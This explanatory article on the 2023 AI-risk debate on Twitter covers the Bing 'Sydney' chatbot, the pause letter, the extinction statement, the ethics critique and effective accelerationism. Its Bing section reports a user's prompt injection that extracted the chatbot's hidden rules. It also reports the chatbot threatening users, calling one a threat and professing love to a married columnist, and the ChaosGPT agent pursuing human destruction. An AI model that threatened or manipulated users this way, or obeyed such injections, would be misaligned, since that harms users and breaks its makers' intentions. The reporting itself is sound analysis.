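# The AI risk debate on Twitter in 2023

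## Twitter in early 2023 and the Bing chatbot called Sydney

In 2023 a long-running disagreement about the dangers of artificial intelligence became a public quarrel, much of it on Twitter, the social network that its owner renamed X that July. The quarrel was prompted by ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Millions of people tried it within weeks. Researchers, who had argued about the risks mostly on specialist forums and at conferences, now argued on Twitter alongside investors, executives and many anonymous accounts.

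Most participants leaned towards one of three camps. The first feared existential risk, or x-risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Its members, including the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. They doubted that anyone knew how to keep such a system working towards its makers' goals. The second camp, AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, studied harms already under way: biased decisions, surveillance, badly paid data work, and the concentration of power in a few firms. The third, which included the investor Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists, believed that AI would do immense good and that fear and regulation were the most likely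 things to prevent it.

Onlookers found this hard to follow. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was because two of the three camps side against the third on almost every important question. People worried about extinction agree with ethics researchers that AI is dangerous and that enthusiasts downplay the dangers. Ethics researchers agree with enthusiasts that talk of extinction is a distraction. Enthusiasts agree with those who fear extinction that AGI may come soon. Commenters objected that real people fit the scheme badly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, worried about both extinction and corporate power, and the heads of the leading AI companies warned of x-risk while building the technology. *AI Risks*, an essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, added another faction, which spoke of AI mainly as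 a contest with China.

People who feared extinction often quoted their p(doom), the Twitter term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. These numbers are hard to compare because they may or may not assume that AGI arrives. Suppose two people both believe there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. One may multiply the two and quote 10%, leaving aside catastrophes from less advanced AI. The other may quote 20%, because they take the arrival of AGI as given.

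### The platform and its owner

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, took part in the dispute. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2014 he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in December 2022 he called ChatGPT "scary good". In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked for a pause in AI development. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI, and in November its chatbot Grok, which drew on live Twitter posts and went first to Twitter's paying subscribers. He also had more reach than anyone else on Twitter, partly because he intervened to increase it. Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, relayed reporting by the newsletter Platformer that Musk threatened to fire engineers after his tweet during the Super Bowl, on 12 February 2023, drew less attention than one by President Biden. The engineers then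 changed the ranking code to boost his tweets by a factor of 1,000, according to the same reporting.

Outsiders found it harder to study the debate on Twitter as the year went on. In February Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, the interface through which other programs read tweets in bulk. Academics had been able to collect up to ten million tweets a month for free. Under the new terms a small allowance cost $100 a month, and large ones reportedly began at about $42,000. In July Musk also limited how many tweets ordinary users could read in a day. Reuters reported in November that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform. Anyone reconstructing the arguments of 2023 therefore relies heavily on screenshots, blog posts and the collections people made before the restrictions.

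### The launch of the new Bing

Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a chatbot for its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list. The programmer Simon Willison collected what followed in *Bing* (2023). Dmitri Brereton checked the launch demonstration's summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts and found that many of the figures were made up. Users then discovered that the chatbot had an internal codename, Sydney, and instructions not to disclose it.

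*Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023) described one of those users, Marvin von Hagen, as a 23-year-old studying technology in Germany. Von Hagen told the chatbot that he was a developer at OpenAI and asked for the full "Sydney document". This was a prompt injection, an input written to make a language model disregard its instructions. The chatbot printed a page or two of rules, which von Hagen tweeted. He then asked the chatbot what it knew about him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. It searched for his name. Its answer listed his university, his 503 Twitter followers and his tweets about the rules, described him as a potential threat, and continued, "My rules are more important than not harming you". A few lines later, it included the sentence that Willison used as his title, "I will not harm you unless you harm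 me first". Von Hagen tweeted excerpts on 14 February.

Other users had been collecting their own transcripts. When a Reddit user asked for showings of the new *Avatar* film, the chatbot argued at length over whether the year was 2022 or 2023 and wrote, "You have not been a good user". According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such cases, the chatbot warned a user who had tweeted about trying the injection that it could publish his personal information and ruin his chances of a job or a degree. *AI #1* (2023), from Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly digest of AI news, included an exchange with an Associated Press reporter in which the chatbot compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. The philosopher Seth Lazar filmed a threat that vanished moments after it appeared. A separate filter seems to have deleted such messages after the model wrote them.

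The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, who published the whole transcript on 16 February. Mowshowitz went through it step by step. Roose began by asking about the codename and the rules. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the hidden part of a personality, and asked what the chatbot's would be like. When he asked which dark wishes it might have, the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, which then disappeared. He asked again, hypothetically, and it listed hacking, misinformation and manipulating users. When he pressed further, the replies turned hostile, and he switched to easier questions. Finally he asked for a secret. The chatbot wrote that it loved him, and when he said he was married, it repeatedly insisted that he was not happy in the marriage. Roose later wrote that he had trouble sleeping.

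Microsoft's first explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the model could lose track of what it was answering, and that it sometimes took on the user's tone. It also reported that 71% of ratings on the AI answers were favourable. Around 17 February, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five turns a session and 50 a day, a turn being one question and one reply. The chatbot also began to end conversations when a user asked about its feelings. Microsoft started raising the limits within days, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* records one of the later increases.

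### How tweets about Bing reached Bing

Von Hagen's exchange depended on the Bing chatbot's ability to search the web, which ChatGPT could not then do. The search results became part of the text that the model continued. Search engines by then indexed popular tweets within hours, so the chatbot could use a tweet about its behaviour in an answer about itself the same day. Users tweeted those answers too.

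Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described this loop in a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post of February 2023. Earlier chatbots had either searched fixed collections of text or been kept secret, so their search results never included descriptions of themselves. Bing searched the web, so every outburst that went viral made another more likely. Gwern later added that Bing was now retrieving the comment, and warned that tests of the chatbot after 16 February might only reflect what people had written about it.

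The loop can't fully explain the chatbot's hostility. When Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked Bing about von Hagen, it found the same tweets but described him as a "friendly and intelligent person". Hostility took more prompting than a question about him. Similar behaviour had also appeared before the famous tweets existed. The magazine Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 about a chatbot named Sydney that told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". According to Semafor, a support worker replied that she was not sure she understood the post.

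Twitter's part in spreading the story is easier to measure because Willison published his traffic figures. On 15 February Musk linked to Willison's post with the comment "Might need a bit more polish". In *Analytics*, Willison (2023) counted 959,000 unique visitors over the following days. About 721,000 came from Twitter, three quarters of the total, and 49,500 came from Hacker News, a programmers' forum where the post had been in first place for a full day. Twitter showed 30.4 million views of Musk's tweet, so if nearly all the Twitter visitors came through it, about 2.4% of views led to a visit. That assumption is Willison's, but the hourly data support it, since page views jumped to around 200,000 an hour when Musk posted. Twitter's engineers had boosted Musk's tweets only days earlier, which may have inflated the view count.

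### Misalignment, haste or imitation

Hubinger, a safety researcher, saw the transcripts as examples of misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend. He was surprised that the failures looked new, and worse than ChatGPT's. He suggested a "scary hypothesis" that Bing ran on a larger model and that this kind of failure gets harder to remove as models become more capable. An earlier paper he had worked on gave some support, finding that larger models, and models with more training by human feedback, more often expressed a wish for power or self-preservation. A commenter replied that the paper showed this only for models playing an "assistant" character. Gwern answered that Microsoft had deployed exactly such a character.

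A cartoon made the same worry easy to share. In December 2022 the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest drew a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless many-eyed creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The creature stands for the model after it has learned from the internet's text, and the mask for the training that makes it polite. A later version by @anthrupad added a human face between the two for the intermediate stage, in which a model learns from example conversations. Thompson reprinted both drawings in February 2023 and asked whether the companies had done a poor job of keeping Sydney at bay or whether Sydney was "simply too strong". The cartoon fairly shows that engineers add the polite manner late, as a comparatively small adjustment. But it also suggests that there is a single creature with its own nature behind the mask, which was the point people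 disputed.

Gwern hypothesised that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's unreleased next model, and that Microsoft had hurriedly trained it on sample dialogues with little or no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI had used this method to train ChatGPT. People compare or rate the model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Gwern argued that the two and a half months or so since ChatGPT's release were too short for Microsoft to build the machinery for RLHF from nothing, and that OpenAI had reason to keep its feedback data to itself. A long presentation by Microsoft's Sarah Bird on how the team had made the chatbot safe described filters and labelled examples but never mentioned RLHF. The transcripts also looked like the output of a model that had only learned to imitate. Such a model repeats itself, and once a conversation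 turns strange it continues in that direction, whereas ChatGPT usually returned to its normal manner. Willison had independently guessed that Microsoft skipped RLHF, though partly because of the leaked rules, which Gwern considered unreliable.

AI ethics researchers objected to how people were talking about the chatbot. Gebru told *The Washington Post*, as Marx reported, that its responses seemed humanlike because its training data contained huge amounts of online conversation. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said in a broadcast on WFAE (2023) that the model had probably learned from Reddit, 4chan and other places where people talk without a filter. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that speaking of a "conversation" with Bing was like saying a calculator had played maths games with her. On this view, Roose asked for a shadow self and got the sort of text that follows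 such a request, and alarming headlines mostly made Microsoft look good by presenting its product as powerful.

Imitation accounts well for what the chatbot wrote, but not for why ChatGPT, which had learned from similar text, mostly didn't write such things. Gwern's hypothesis does explain the difference, and a remark by Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, fits it. In *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that after many turns of rude or strange messages, the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next line instead of replying. Narayanan found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had done without the safeguards OpenAI had used, and called it disingenuous to treat the failures as a matter of tone. Ethics researchers and people who feared extinction could therefore agree about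 Microsoft's conduct even though they disagreed about the chatbot itself.

The chatbot was misaligned in the sense that it clearly behaved in ways Microsoft did not intend. It is less clear whether it had aims, since it kept no memory between sessions, could do little except search and write, and no report shows it carrying out a threat. Hubinger's guess about size also looks weaker now, because the released version of GPT-4, with RLHF, produced no comparable run of hostile transcripts. A more ordinary concern remains, which is that a large company released a system to the public without knowing how it would behave.

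Part of Gwern's account is now established. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, "customized for search", according to Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023). Fortune quotes the company's description of it as an early version. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a June report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against integrating the model without further training. Gwern took this as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. It is good evidence, but further training could mean several things, so the absence of RLHF remains an inference.

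Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that Microsoft ran the Indian tests without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests used GPT-4, but admitted it after the investigation appeared. Parakhin discussed Sydney in *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space. The topics listed in the show notes include why Sydney's personality "was not an accident". This suggests that Microsoft meant the chatbot to have a personality, but not that it meant the chatbot to threaten students.

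### GPT-4 and the spring's agents

GPT-4's public release on 14 March gave each camp new material to argue with. A week later Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described tests of an early version on mathematics, programming, law and drawing with code, and concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of AGI. Critics replied that outsiders could not check the claim because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data. At the end of March the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 list steps toward a goal, carried them out using web searches and files, and fed the results back to GPT-4 for the next round. Within days an anonymous user had set up a copy called ChaosGPT with goals that included destroying humanity. It searched for the most powerful nuclear weapon, found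 the Soviet Tsar Bomba, and tweeted about it until Twitter suspended the account. Most people laughed, but those who feared extinction pointed out that ChaosGPT was funny only because it was incompetent, and that someone had deliberately given an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity about a week after AutoGPT's release.

### What people tweeted about ChatGPT

The quarrels among the camps were a small part of what Twitter users wrote about AI that spring. For *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) collected 368,359 English tweets from 13 February to 4 June 2023. They removed duplicates and tweets with no engagement, which left 178,416. They then used ChatGPT to identify 62 topics in about 2,000 of the most popular tweets, merge these into five, and sort every tweet into one of the five or "Other". ChatGPT's labels for whether a tweet was critical or general agreed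 well with the researchers' own (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The largest topic, "Concerns", accounted for 28.25% of the tweets. It covered invented citations, dull or offensive answers and, occasionally, machines replacing people. "Ethics", which included bias, transparency and accountability, accounted for 13.59%, about the same as comparisons between AI products. Only 42.10% of the "Ethics" tweets were negative in tone, so negative tweets about ethics made up just under 6% of the total. The median "Ethics" tweet drew more engagement than the median "Concerns" tweet, and academics and journalists wrote many of the most popular "Ethics" tweets.

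Even these shares probably overstate how critical Twitter was. Cohen and colleagues searched for tweets that paired ChatGPT or GPT-4 with words of judgement such as "great", "impressed", "fake", "damage" and "dangerous", so plain remarks about using the product were less likely to enter the sample. The "Ethics" category includes complaints about sexist answers, but also complaints that ChatGPT would joke about men and not about women, which one person blamed on "left wing bias", so it does not correspond to the camp of AI ethics researchers.

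## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the charge of distraction

Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the argument widened from one chatbot to the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival. Fortune noted that physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set it up. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* names the Musk Foundation as its largest listed donor in 2021.

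The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The letter also asked for measures that did not depend on a pause, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) repeated this. Its reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. The pause would be hard to apply in practice, because outsiders knew too little about GPT-4 to say which systems counted as more powerful.

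### Who signed, and why

Forged signatures damaged the letter early on. Brandon Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were at the top of the list before the press embargo lifted. Altman would have been asking his own company to stop. The institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name appeared again once the letter was spreading on Twitter. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported two more forgeries, in the names of Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun tweeted that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. The institute then stopped displaying new names until it could vet them. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they didn't trust any of the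 list, although the signatures of Musk, Bengio and most of the other famous people on it were real.

For *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21 about why they had signed. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The interviewees wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act and get the public's attention. Their worries included misinformation, scams, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power. The sample is small and leans towards MIT, but it suggests that many signatories shared the ethics researchers'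 concerns.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, fitted no camp. He had long criticised language models as unreliable and overhyped. He told Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) that he signed the letter because of misinformation. On his newsletter, he wrote that he had no hand in drafting it but supported its spirit. ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research* reported that several AI experts dismissed the letter as hype. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus granted that complaint but thought it did not weaken the case for reining in systems already released. He later admitted that he doubted a pause would make much difference and had signed mostly to stand with AI's critics.

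Marcus did not sign the shorter statement about extinction that followed in May, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that the scenarios were "not that concrete", but he also thought that future systems might be harder to control than present ones. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he called attacking people for worrying about the wrong risks "an ever popular sport on Twitter" and wrote that there was "enough risk to go around".

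### Yudkowsky's case for shutting it down

Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought the letter asked for far too little. His article in TIME on 29 March argued roughly as follows:

1. The dangerous point comes when AI is smarter than people. A lab could pass it without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance what a new model will be able to do.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. One that does not care will use whatever it needs for its own ends, including the atoms people are made of.
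3. People would lose a conflict with it. It would not stay inside computers for long, since anyone can already email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.
4. Engineers usually learn from failure, but the first failure here would kill everyone. Making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.
5. The labs can't stop by themselves, because each expects the others to carry on.

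He concluded that governments should ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. He said they should also cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, lower the cap over time and track every advanced chip sold.

The argument depends most on its second and fourth steps. A reader can agree that nobody can yet give a machine the right goals and still doubt that the result would usually be fatal, a claim the article mostly asserts. The fourth step assumes that lessons from weaker systems will not apply to stronger ones. Microsoft learned from Sydney within days, but Sydney could not hide its failures or resist correction. The main disagreement is perhaps whether the same approach would work on a system that could do both.

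Discussion on Twitter focused on one line. Yudkowsky had written that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics said he was calling for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear first strikes. Over the next two days, he argued on Twitter that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had been open about what enforcement could involve so that people could weigh it. He said "violence" normally means unlawful force, whereas he was proposing a treaty and its enforcement. He also denied proposing first use of nuclear weapons, saying he meant that allies should bomb the site with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

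The reply rebuts the nuclear misreading, since the article did not propose a nuclear strike, but it is less convincing on the rest. Treaties ordinarily bind only the states that sign them, and Yudkowsky conceded that bombing a non-signatory would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. People sympathetic to his cause objected that the plan made sense only to someone almost certain of doom, and that it looked insane at odds below 20%. The article still spread widely. A reporter raised it at a White House briefing, and within days Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

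In February Yudkowsky had told the visibly shaken hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that he expected everyone to die. At the end of March the podcaster Lex Fridman published an interview with him that ran more than three hours. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands that spring, held street protests demanding a pause, starting in May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

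### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Until May, sceptics could treat fear of extinction as a preoccupation of Yudkowsky, who had no degree, and his readers. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and LeCun for research on neural networks that underlies all the current models. He tweeted that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

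On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Bengio signed too. The statement named no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all accept it. Its shorter list of prominent signatories was also easier to check than the March one. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called it a "coming out" for people who had kept their worries private, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

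After that it was hard to say that only cranks had this fear, and critics more often attacked the signatories' motives. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". That suspicion was reasonable about executives who were selling the technology, but less so about Hinton, who had just given up his job at Google, or Bengio, who was an academic.

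Hinton had changed his mind partly because of how digital models learn. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging parameters, which brains cannot do, so a model may know far more than any person. He also thought that a system pursuing almost any goal would learn that gaining more control helps it achieve that goal. Bengio, who had signed the March letter, told reporters at the time that AI was concentrating power dangerously and could destabilise democracy. By late May he was also arguing that a small error in specifying a system's goal could lead it to act against people, and that even if scientists learned to build safe systems, somebody might deliberately build a dangerous one.

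LeCun thought all this was premature. He argued that language models predict text and cannot plan or understand the physical world. Nobody had a design for a machine as clever as a dog, he said, so nobody could yet say how to make a superhuman one safe. He also argued that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not necessarily come with intelligence. He said engineers would build safe objectives into AI and improve it gradually, as they had improved jet engines.

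LeCun's point about dominance answers the fear of ambitious machines, but not Hinton's fear that a system without any evolved drive could seek control simply because control is useful. The three differed more deeply on whether engineers can write objectives that still work as intended in a very capable system, and no experiment in 2023 could settle that. LeCun's doubts about capability now look weaker. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that by 2025 AI could perform well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected, and that AI systems increasingly act as autonomous agents. This progress strengthens only part of Hinton's case, because a more capable system is not necessarily hostile.

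Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the extinction statement. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll. It did not measure how much voters cared about the issue compared with others. Agreement was lower among Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% of whom agreed with the same wording in 2024.

### The ethics researchers' case

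The March letter's first citation was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It had warned that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their data and produce fluent text without understanding. Its authors were angry to find it cited. Bender tweeted that the risks had never been about AI being too powerful, but about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and the information people rely on. Gebru pointed out that the letter would pause future models while ignoring harm from GPT-4, including the trauma badly paid workers in Africa suffered from the material they had to sort.

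On 31 March all four published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported, but rejected the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them. One of the recommendations they endorsed, on watermarks and provenance (records of where a piece of media came from), was one they had proposed themselves in 2021. They wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

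The people they criticised sometimes confirmed the grievance. When *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the risks Gebru had described, he called superhuman AI "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" (Silva, 2026, *Whose Safety?*). On the other side, *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records complaints that ethics researchers answered arguments with ridicule, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect". It traces much of the quarrel to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. People who think it likely will find bias a smaller matter, while those who think it almost impossible will wonder why anyone keeps bringing it up.

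Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres offered a different explanation in 2023, the TESCREAL thesis. The acronym covers transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance human beings), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The effective altruism (EA) movement uses evidence to choose how to do the most good, and funds much of the research on AI risk. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share people and ideas, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. On their account, the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both serve to justify building AGI, a system with no defined purpose that nobody could properly test.

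Critics said the thesis lumps together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan, in the EA-linked magazine *Asterisk*, argued that Gebru and Torres treated separate philosophies as one movement and took thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The thesis has some basis, since rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists overlap heavily in membership and funding. But an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true, so the history of transhumanism has no bearing on whether Hinton's argument about copies sharing what they learn is sound.

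### Does talk of extinction distract?

The practical charge was that talk of x-risk draws attention away from present harms. In June a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The charge may be about individuals, who hear about extinction and stop worrying about bias. It may also be about what institutions put on their agendas and fund.

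Some figures from 2023 count against the charge of distraction. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each saw a jump in Twitter followers around the time of the spring's coverage of extinction or soon after. An analyst who worked in AI governance, closer to the x-risk camp, ran a regression on Google searches from January 2022 onward. Interest in x-risk had little measurable effect on searches for most ethics topics. It was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. The regression assumes that nothing unmeasured drove both kinds of interest, which is unlikely for 2023. The Ford Foundation also increased its funding for DAIR, from $1 million over three years in 2021 to $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. However, foundations decide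 such grants months ahead, and nobody knows what DAIR would have received if x-risk had drawn less attention.

Experiments give better evidence about individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter. The items about existential threat raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than catastrophe.

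In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Together, the three experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines crowd out concern about immediate harms, though they can't show what months of such coverage would do.

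They also do not test institutions, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A minister planning a single summit must leave some issues out even if voters care about all of them. Silva found some evidence on this by using a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety research, defined narrowly as work centred on highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. But Silva also notes that most of the safety frameworks published by leading AI companies set triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. That looks like the agenda effect that ethics researchers feared, though it is unclear whether companies would have set triggers for discrimination if nobody had mentioned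 extinction.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of links stay within safety or within ethics. About 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The division may be less sharp than these figures suggest, because the keywords used to sort authors placed 51% of those in the network in a mixed category. The separation leaves few people able to explain each side to the other, but it doesn't show that one side takes money from the other.

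### What the warnings led to

No leading lab paused. The Future of Life Institute then issued a statement, dated September 2025, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute lists 134,015 signatures for that statement, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity.

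## Effective accelerationism and the naming of its founder

Effective accelerationism, the movement that answered these warnings most loudly, was older than ChatGPT. In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism", and he and three other pseudonymous users explained the idea in a newsletter. The name, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", mocked effective altruism and borrowed from accelerationism, a school of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a force that remakes society by itself. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Several people replied asking what e/acc was, and Gebru called its founders "absolutely bonkers".

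Few people knew until December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says he started the account to try out ideas without having to answer for them under his own name. He thought that Twitter's algorithms were spreading pessimism about technology, and that people who expect decline help to bring it about. He wanted optimism to spread just as easily.

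### The doctrine

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points on Jezos's newsletter, sets out the reasoning. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, which in practice mostly means waste heat. The idea comes from the physicist Jeremy England. The *Notes* conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this well.
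2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all cases of this tendency. Living things make copies of themselves, which use more energy. Intelligence finds patterns that lead to resources. Under capitalism, companies compete and resources go to those that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself "a form of intelligence".
3. Competition adapts better than central control. Regulators see only part of a chaotic system, understand it through crude models, and can do great damage if they become corrupt. The *Notes* also cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness.
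4. People should therefore speed the process up and let markets find uses for each new technology.
5. The goal is for intelligence and consciousness to grow and spread to the stars, which will require non-biological bodies. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

The first premise is stronger than the physics supports. The theorem behind it compares a process with the same process run backwards. The forward version is more likely by a factor of e^s, where s is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A burning log produces so much entropy that this factor is enormous, which is why logs never unburn. But the theorem does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use. England's theory does compare different outcomes, but it is a hypothesis about matter driven by an outside source of energy. The outcome also depends on which arrangements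 the matter can easily reach. Verdon pointed out that a person produces more heat than a rock of the same mass, but a fire produces more than either, so producing more heat does not show that the universe favors something.

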